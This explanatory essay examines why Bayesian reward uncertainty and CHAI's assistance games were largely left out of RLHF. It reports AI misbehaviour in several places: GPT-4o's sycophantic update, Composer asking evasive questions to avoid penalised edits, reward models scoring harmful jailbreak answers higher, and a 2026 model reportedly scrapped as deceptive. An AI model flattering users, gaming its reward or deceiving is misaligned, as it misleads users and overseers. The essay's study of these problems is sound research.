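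Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also came close to using an ensemble. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one while scoring its outputs with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign of overoptimization. The researchers used this disagreement to measure how robust training was. They could also have lowered the reward where the two models disagreed, but that would have required running both large models during training. A preference for simplicity might explain why they didn't, but this is a guess.

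Continuous feedback later returned in a much more elaborate form. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

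Cursor's other training is also complicated. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that teaching Composer to use its tools requires running hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments at once. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and created harder ones during training.

A Bayesian last layer would be a small addition to a pipeline like this. Companies evidently accept complexity when it produces a measurable improvement, so a general preference for simple pipelines cannot explain why they still leave out the posterior. That preference better explains the omission in 2019, when a small team was struggling to get the basic method to run.

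### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

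Suppose, for example, that a careful answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 on the primary signal and 1 on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the careful answer wins 0.80 to 0.52. At 60%, the flattering answer wins 0.64 to 0.60.

User approval also affected the decision to release the update. The users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

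This is the best direct evidence that immediate approval influences both training and product decisions. It also shows that the influence has a limit, because OpenAI withdrew a model within days even though test users had liked it.

A reward posterior would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Suppose good answers get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and the developer assumes bad answers get one 20% of the time. If an answer is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, ten independent thumbs-up make the odds that it is good about a million to one. But if bad answers that flatter the user get a thumbs-up 70% of the time, the correct odds are only 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79%. With the wrong model of how users rate answers, Bayesian inference would have made the developer more confident in the flattering answer.

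### How often language models ask

When a system is uncertain about what someone wants, the simplest cautious response is to ask. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages in real conversations with ChatGPT models and Bing Chat. About 2% of the assistants' messages asked for or offered clarification, compared with 6% of the users' messages.

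However, in a third dataset, where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages. The researchers warn that the datasets cover different tasks and are hard to compare directly. The difference was larger in how often messages gave more than the user had asked for, which was 45% for language models and 5% for people playing assistants. Language models often seem to cover several possible meanings in one long answer where a person would give a short one.

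The researchers also built a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from real users. When a request called for a clarifying or follow-up question, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked one only 2.22% of the time. However, the benchmark identifies these requests only roughly. It relies on a model that predicts how users will continue the conversation, and that model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

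Newer models also tend to answer at once. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous requests and simulated a user who had one meaning in mind. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on ambiguous factual questions. The first three rows are averages per conversation, and the count of irrelevant questions gives more weight to later ones.

| | No instruction | Told to ask if unclear | Improved prompt |
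|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these | 32% | 25% | 39% |

When told to ask clarifying questions, GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong assumptions, but it asked many useless questions and the average conversation more than doubled in length. An improved prompt, based on a review of 600 earlier conversations, gave a better balance. Users could therefore dislike a model's questions because they are badly asked. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) also describes clarifying behavior as rare in practice, although researchers have developed several ways to train it.

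### Whether preference training discourages questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether training language models on preferences makes them ask fewer questions. They took conversations between people about emotional support, language teaching and charitable donations, and had models write the expert's next message. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human experts' messages were follow-up questions and 3.1% were clarifying questions. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 10.8% and zero.

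To find the cause, the researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B on demonstrations and then with DPO. After DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error. The longer DPO continued, the less often the model asked questions at the points where human experts had asked them. In a separate set of models trained on human feedback, the overall rate of questions and acknowledgments fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO and 12.1% after DPO. Preference training therefore seems to reduce questions in general, but the evidence about clarifying questions is weak because the models hardly asked any to begin with.

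The DPO data offers a possible reason. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count included every kind of question, even offers of further help, and the dataset was synthetic, so the difference does not show that human raters dislike clarifying questions.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that LLMs ask too few clarifying questions because of how companies collect ratings. Raters usually judge only the next message, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question whose benefit comes later.

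Suppose 60 of 100 raters mean one thing by a request and 40 mean another. If a direct answer assumes the first meaning, the 60 prefer it to a clarifying question and the other 40 prefer the question. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score the answer about 0.4 points higher than the question. But if the raters judged the finished conversation, the question could satisfy all 100 of them, while the direct answer would satisfy only 60.

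The researchers tested ratings of this second kind with simulated users. Each model asked a question, received a reply and then answered. The researchers scored the final answers from 0 to 100 by how well they matched what each user wanted. The table shows the results for three ways of training a model to ask questions.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
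| Plus DPO, using a reward model trained on single messages | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus DPO, using the outcome of the conversation | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model for single messages poorly predicted which questions would help. This supports part of the researchers' explanation, but the test compared questions with each other, so it does not measure whether raters prefer getting an answer over being asked a question.

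### When asking has no penalty

Cursor is a rare example of a company that changed a reward because its model asked too many questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and the model received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Cursor changed the reward because this behavior would otherwise have made edits much rarer.

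Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 2 and a question earns 0. The model should then keep asking until an edit has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. If each question instead loses 0.5 points, the model should edit as soon as the chance is above one half. The same calculation applies to Alice's robot at the lava field.

Cursor's researchers say they want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the company was discouraging only evasive questions. Their account also shows that a model can learn to ask questions to avoid risk even if it has no reward posterior.

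### How users respond to questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions displease users. In the study, 180 people faced everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received an answer at once, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were more satisfied, felt better understood, and accepted 60% of the answers without changes, compared with 46% in the other group.

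This is strong evidence against the claim that asking pleases users less, at least for short, relevant questions. The researchers had rated a larger set of questions for usefulness and chosen from those, and participants only had to pick between two options. The researchers note that products from OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to ask clarifying questions.

In the study, two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the limit was one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent about a third less time reading. They were also more likely to accept a mistake on a topic they had been asked about.

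This matters for the off-switch game because the robot relies on the person's judgment. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 20, acting at once was worth 4 points. People who had answered questions accepted 76% of correct answers and 52% of faulty ones. If they allowed good and bad actions at those rates, waiting would also be worth 4 points, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting. At the other group's rates of 61% and 39%, waiting would be worth only 3.3 points. The comparison is rough, because people who reject an answer can ask for a better one, while a rejected action in the game is worth nothing.

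### Asking well without a reward posterior

Better questions may not require a posterior either. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as:

value = (expected result of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected result of the best action now)

Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog. The table is equally likely to be oak or pine, and the food is equally likely to be toast or cereal. Getting the table right is worth 10 points and getting the food right is worth 1, so asking about the table raises the expected score by 5 points, while asking about the food raises it by only 0.5. A method that measured only how much each answer reduced uncertainty would rate the two questions equally.

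To train a model to ask valuable questions, the researchers took detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and wrote a short request from the rest. An 8-billion-parameter model could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. The researchers then tested it with 76 people, who each tried to recreate reference images. People came significantly closer to the reference image with the trained model than with the original, while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

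The formula requires an expectation over what the user might want, but the researchers never compute a posterior. They describe the model's estimate of the user's wishes as implicit. A company could use this method to make its assistant ask better questions while keeping a single reward function.

### Labeling costs and researchers without a product

Commercial incentives should also have favored uncertainty estimates in one respect, because human labels are expensive. The 100,000 comparisons in Gleave and Irving's estimate would take more than 8,300 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $250,000. Fifty full-time labelers would need about four weeks, so a method that needed half as many labels would save $125,000 and about two weeks. A large AI company might not care much about the money, but the delay would matter if it retrained every week.

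Ensembles did not reliably save labels when researchers tested them on language models. This is a simpler explanation for the lack of interest than a commercial preference for overconfident products, because a method with large, reliable savings should have been easy to justify within a company.

The timing also weakens the commercial explanation. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, gives research reasons for that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Christiano wanted to show it could work so that researchers could move on to its harder problems. He also argued that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if RLHF needed far too many human labels.

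Christiano wrote this after ChatGPT's release and was defending his own work. One commenter replied that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success and had an effect comparable to $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that the conversational format and easy access had mattered more. Even if the commenter was right, OpenAI's researchers were already using single reward models in 2019, well before they had a mass-market product like ChatGPT to protect.

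Academic researchers have less reason to please customers, but many of them also work without a reward posterior. Zhang, Knox and Choi, at two US universities, used DPO to train models to ask questions. Pranav M R and colleagues, most of them at MIT, used reinforcement learning with a single reward. Companies may still have influenced these choices indirectly, because both groups started from models released by companies and used training methods already common in industry.

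## What CHAI researchers carried elsewhere and what they left

Several CHAI researchers who had helped develop the Bayesian methods later joined AI companies or safety nonprofits, where they could have argued for a reward posterior. Their background makes commercial incentives and unfamiliarity poor explanations for what they did next. Some have explained why they turned to other problems. Others kept working on parts of the original proposal and tested them at a much larger scale in two later papers.

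### Where the researchers went

Researchers who join a company don't necessarily bring their earlier ideas into its products. A paper that builds on an idea, a training recipe that includes it, or a statement from someone involved would be better evidence of influence.

Rohin Shah did his doctorate at CHAI and later worked as a research scientist at DeepMind. While there, he argued in an interview with the podcaster Robin Chauhan that nobody who writes a reward function by hand has checked it against every possible situation. He preferred to train a system on people's demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, which show what it should do in particular situations. He and several Berkeley colleagues had organized a competition to train Minecraft agents for tasks such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. The organizers supplied no reward function and allowed any method. Shah kept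 CHAI's criticism of hand-written goals, but neither his argument nor the competition required a distribution over rewards.

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote both of CHAI's 2016 papers, took a post at Google DeepMind and kept publishing from Berkeley. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a short overview of the field, lists three of her recent papers. One solves a large assistance game in Minecraft. Another is about assisting people without inferring their rewards. The third trains language model agents to empower people.

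Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 papers, moved to MIT and continued to study the errors reward models make when learning from human feedback. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. His earlier experiment with Irving is the most direct documented attempt by a CHAI researcher to measure a language reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Lawrence Chan went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do.

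RLHF did not reach industry through any of these moves. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it at OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues called their 2017 method a special case of the assistance game, but it is unclear whether CHAI's theory shaped the method or only gave them a way to describe it. No known public document traces the training of Google's language models to assistance games or IRD, although Shah and Dragan both worked there.

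### People who are still learning what they want

Chan has given the most detailed account of why one line of this work ended. He came to CHAI as an intern in June 2017, and Hadfield-Menell suggested a project that would drop the original assistance game's assumption that people know their own reward function. People often can't tell whether they like durian, for example, until they try it.

In the published version, there are several possible actions, each with its own average reward. At each step, the person suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the person sees how good the result was.

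Suppose someone has eaten the soup at a restaurant, which is worth 6 points to them, but has never tried the curry. There is a 40% chance that the curry is worth 10 points to them and a 60% chance that it is worth 0. A robot that assumes people know their own tastes concludes that this person prefers soup. If it orders soup for the next 30 days, the total is 180 points. If it instead orders the curry once, and then whichever dish was better, the average total is:

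0.4 × (30 × 10) + 0.6 × (0 + 29 × 6) = 224.4

According to the paper's main theorem, a robot that ignores the fact that a person is still learning what they like can prevent them from ever finding out, however long the two interact.

The more realistic assumption made the computation much harder. In the original assistance game, the robot tracks a probability distribution over the person's reward function. In the new version, it has to track a distribution over what the person believes about their reward function. Standard solvers that store this distribution explicitly scaled badly, so Chan used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, whose memory could replace the explicit distribution. This worked with a few simple simulated people. On some of the problems, hours of computing with a standard solver showed that the network's strategy was optimal.

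As of 2026, Chan thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. By 2022, training a reward model on human preferences had become standard, but in a cruder form than CHAI had proposed. The person did not act alongside the AI system, and the method did not explicitly account for the possibility that people were unsure of their own preferences. Chan's explanation is that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory was not very fruitful. He believes the paper mainly affected his own career, by teaching him to implement PPO and present research. He took those skills, but not the formalism, into his later work.

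Chan also criticizes the paper for studying such a simple setting, so its lack of influence is weak evidence about assistance games in general. His claim that assistance games were too hard to apply has more support. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, who kept working on them, write that researchers had largely dismissed them for complex settings because the difficulties seemed insurmountable.

### Uncertainty in the training setup and in the trained model

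Shah's reason for moving on is different, and would apply even if assistance games were easy to solve. He divides the alignment problem into deciding what an AI system should do and making the system do it. Assistance games address the first part, on the view that a system should act like an assistant that is unsure what people want. Shah considers the second part more pressing and spends most of his time on it.

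His argument depends on how deep learning works. Training searches possible programs for one that performs well on the training examples. Nobody directly designs the program it finds, which is the part that acts intelligently. Many programs can behave the same way on those examples. Some might keep track of several possible goals and narrow them down by watching people, but others might not.

Suppose a developer trains a flight-booking assistant in a simulated assistance game. Every ambiguous request in training is missing the date, and the assistant gets a high reward for asking for it. One program that would earn this reward considers which flights the customer might want and asks a question if the answer would change its choice. Another has learned only to ask for a date if there isn't one. The two behave identically in training. When a customer later asks for a flight to London without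 naming an airport, the first program asks which airport and the second guesses.

Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where a designer could build in uncertainty about the reward.

Shah's argument is a strong objection to the claim that assistance training guarantees a cautious system. It is a weaker objection to the claim that such training would help, because a wider range of ambiguous requests would rule out many of the simple programs. It also doesn't apply to every use of a reward posterior. Pessimism, for example, changes which behavior the model learns, which could reduce reward hacking even if the trained model had no uncertainty of its own. The argument may explain why Shah stopped working on assistance games, but not why companies left ensembles or pessimism out of RLHF.

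Other alignment researchers disagree about how much of the original agenda remains. Alex Turner thinks, with moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Daniel Filan, who also did his doctorate at CHAI, disagrees. He thinks people can use deep learning for assistance games to the extent they can use it for anything, and he points to earlier work that did so in small settings. Shah, who co-wrote one such paper, also rejects the word "irrelevant", but describes himself as mildly against further work on the subject.

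Shah also credits the research with correctly predicting that AI systems would behave much more like assistants than like autonomous agents with fixed goals, as chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude do. But he doubts that CHAI's theory of assistance games did much to cause this. He thinks CHAI deserves more credit for the shift from hand-written rewards to human feedback, because it did a lot of the early research on RLHF.

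### Disagreement that a reward model can't see

Hadfield-Menell's later work stayed closer to the original proposal. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of "hidden context", their term for information that affects labelers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the labeler followed.

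One of their examples is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point when a response mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points on average. But only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores that response about 1.4 points lower than the one that doesn't.

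Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another response. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so a shortage of data does not explain the ranking.

The ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 55% of labelers value responses A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 points, and the other 45% value them at 0, 2 and 1.

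| Response | Average value | Comparisons won against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 55% |
| B | 1.45 | 72.5% |
| C | 0.45 | 22.5% |

Response A has the highest average value and wins a majority against both B and C, but the reward model ranks B first because every labeler prefers B to C. The model's ranking matches the average values if hidden context affects all responses in the same random way. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

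Bayesian methods have this problem too. If a developer computed a posterior over reward functions that give each response one score, more comparisons would concentrate the posterior on the ranking B, A, C. Labelers can exploit the same effect, since misreporting a preference under a Borda count can get them a result they prefer.

### Distributional preference learning

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that a labeler prefers A to B is then:

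P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher, the chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each response, the other version assigns probabilities to several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that some labelers love and others hate.

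The researchers first tried the method on artificial data. Options ran from 0 to 1, and each option's average value equaled its number. Above 0.8, the value was either double that number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, which by direct calculation ranks option 0.5 above option 0.9. The new method correctly showed a wide spread of scores above 0.8.

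Siththaranjan and colleagues then used Anthropic's comparison data for language models. For half of the comparisons, labelers chose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all of them gets no information about which instruction applied. The researchers suspected that this makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers, because many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness.

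To test this, they collected pairs of responses to known jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. The cautious versions in the table use the 1st percentile of a response's score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
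| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is about μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because labelers who judged helpfulness would like it and those who judged harm would not. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the 1st percentiles are about −1.5 for the harmful answer and 0.3 for the refusal, so the cautious rule selects the refusal.

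The best cautious version gave the harmful response the higher score about half as often as the ordinary reward model did, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower. The distribution alone did not help, since without the cautious rule both new versions gave harmful responses the higher score more often than the ordinary model did.

The method can also measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. In the version that uses means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. The numbers depend heavily on the version, but the combined data had the lowest share in both, as expected.

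The method is an encouraging test of scale because it runs on a language reward model and real human comparisons, and changes little besides the model's output. It keeps the need for a good model of human feedback from CHAI's original ideas, and it uses the spread of scores as a reason for caution.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues state that this spread represents hidden context rather than epistemic uncertainty, so it is not a reward posterior. The spread also may not be wide for a response unlike anything in the data, which is where errors tend to turn up during reinforcement learning. The experiment only tested which of two existing responses a reward model preferred. The researchers did not train a chatbot against their cautious scores, so the 13.4% is not the rate at which a finished chatbot would give in to jailbreaks.

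### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, returned to the full assistance game in *AssistanceZero*. Earlier experiments had mostly used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward functions. In the new game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with over 20,000 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

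The person and the assistant share a reward of 1 point for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one. If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average. It should therefore place a block it is 90% sure of, which would gain 0.8 points on average, but not one it is 30% sure of, which would lose 0.4. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

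The researchers first tried PPO with a recurrent network, the general approach Chan had used in 2017, but the resulting assistant built essentially none of the house. The simulated person completed 70.8% of the house alone and 71.6% with the assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on what the simulated person did, which made it harder to tell whether the assistant's own actions had helped.

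Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding an incentive to place correct blocks raised its share of the house to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only its own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

Their solution was to separate predicting the goal from choosing an action. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the reward, but an assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

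- the probability that each action is the best one;
- the total reward it expects from now on;
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The predictions about blocks are an approximate reward posterior. The search uses them and the person's predicted actions to estimate the result of each possible move.

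Training repeats three steps:

1. The program draws a house from a training set and shows it to a simulated person but not to the assistant.
2. The two build together, with the assistant choosing its actions by search.
3. The program reveals the house and trains the network. The predictions of blocks and of the person's actions move toward what was true, the action probabilities move toward what the search chose, and the expected reward moves toward the reward that followed.

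Revealing the house makes the posterior much easier to learn. The network sees thousands of cases in which the true goal is known, so it can learn to infer goals without explicitly using Bayes' rule. Developers of ordinary RLHF have no such examples, because nobody can write down the true reward function behind a labeler's choice.

With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. This result bears on Shah's argument because a designer built the search and explicit goal predictions into training, but the trained network could then act without searching over those predictions. Its good performance does not show whether it was still weighing several possible houses.

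### Simulating the person

An assistant trained with a simulated person can learn habits that don't suit real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations with recordings of five people building houses. The table shows the prediction error for some of the simulations, where lower is better.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
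| Maximizes reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The first simulation approximates a common assumption in reward inference, that people choose actions with some randomness but favor those with higher reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) makes a similar assumption about designers. This simulation predicted people's actions very badly and built far too quickly. The simulation that combined imitation with planning was the most realistic overall, and the researchers used it for their main comparison.

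| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained on demonstrations | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then had real people build the same house alone and with each of three helpers: the assistant trained on demonstrations, AssistanceZero and an expert human. Participants rated the helpers' usefulness at 1.7, 3.1 and 4.0 respectively on a five-point scale. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They also liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove similar ones.

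### From houses to conversations

AssistanceZero is good evidence that assistance games can work with more than a handful of goals. But Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with training on demonstrations, which is only the first step of RLHF, and not with full RLHF, the method assistance games would have to replace. They left out full RLHF because people could not easily judge a single step in Minecraft, such as moving left instead of up.

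They describe how a developer could apply the approach to language models but did not test it. The actions would be chat messages, and the goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play a user with a task in mind. Another would read the task at the end of the conversation and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the reward would depend on the finished task, the assistant would gain from asking clarifying questions. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some of which the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user had missed.

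Parts of this plan would be harder to carry out than in Minecraft. A program can count wrong blocks exactly in Minecraft, but a language model's score for a conversation is itself a proxy reward, which the assistant could learn to exploit. The test houses also came from the same dataset as the training houses, while real users will have goals that no collection of tasks includes. If the simulated user explained things more clearly than real people do, the assistant would learn to expect clear explanations.

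### Russell's position in 2026

Russell has not given up the original proposal. In fall 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell's reaction: "I think it's about time."

According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He considers that unattainable. He also criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a goal and the machine pursues it. This worked in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive to an elevator or greet a visitor.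 It becomes dangerous when a system has many more options, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold.

Russell's position is consistent with CHAI's aim, since the assistance game also starts from the premise that nobody can specify the goal perfectly. In November, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he still proposes AI systems that remain uncertain about their goals. He also warned that developers train chatbots to please users, who may then get the answers they want instead of true ones. When a system lacks information, Russell wants it to put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. That goes beyond the original assistance game, which includes only one person.

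Russell mostly describes how a system should treat its goal, while Shah is concerned with how to make a trained network treat its goal that way. Russell's policy proposal partly avoids this difficulty. According to InternetUA, he wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they certify passenger aircraft after long testing. A developer could meet such a requirement with any training method that produced a safe enough model, whether or not it used a reward posterior.
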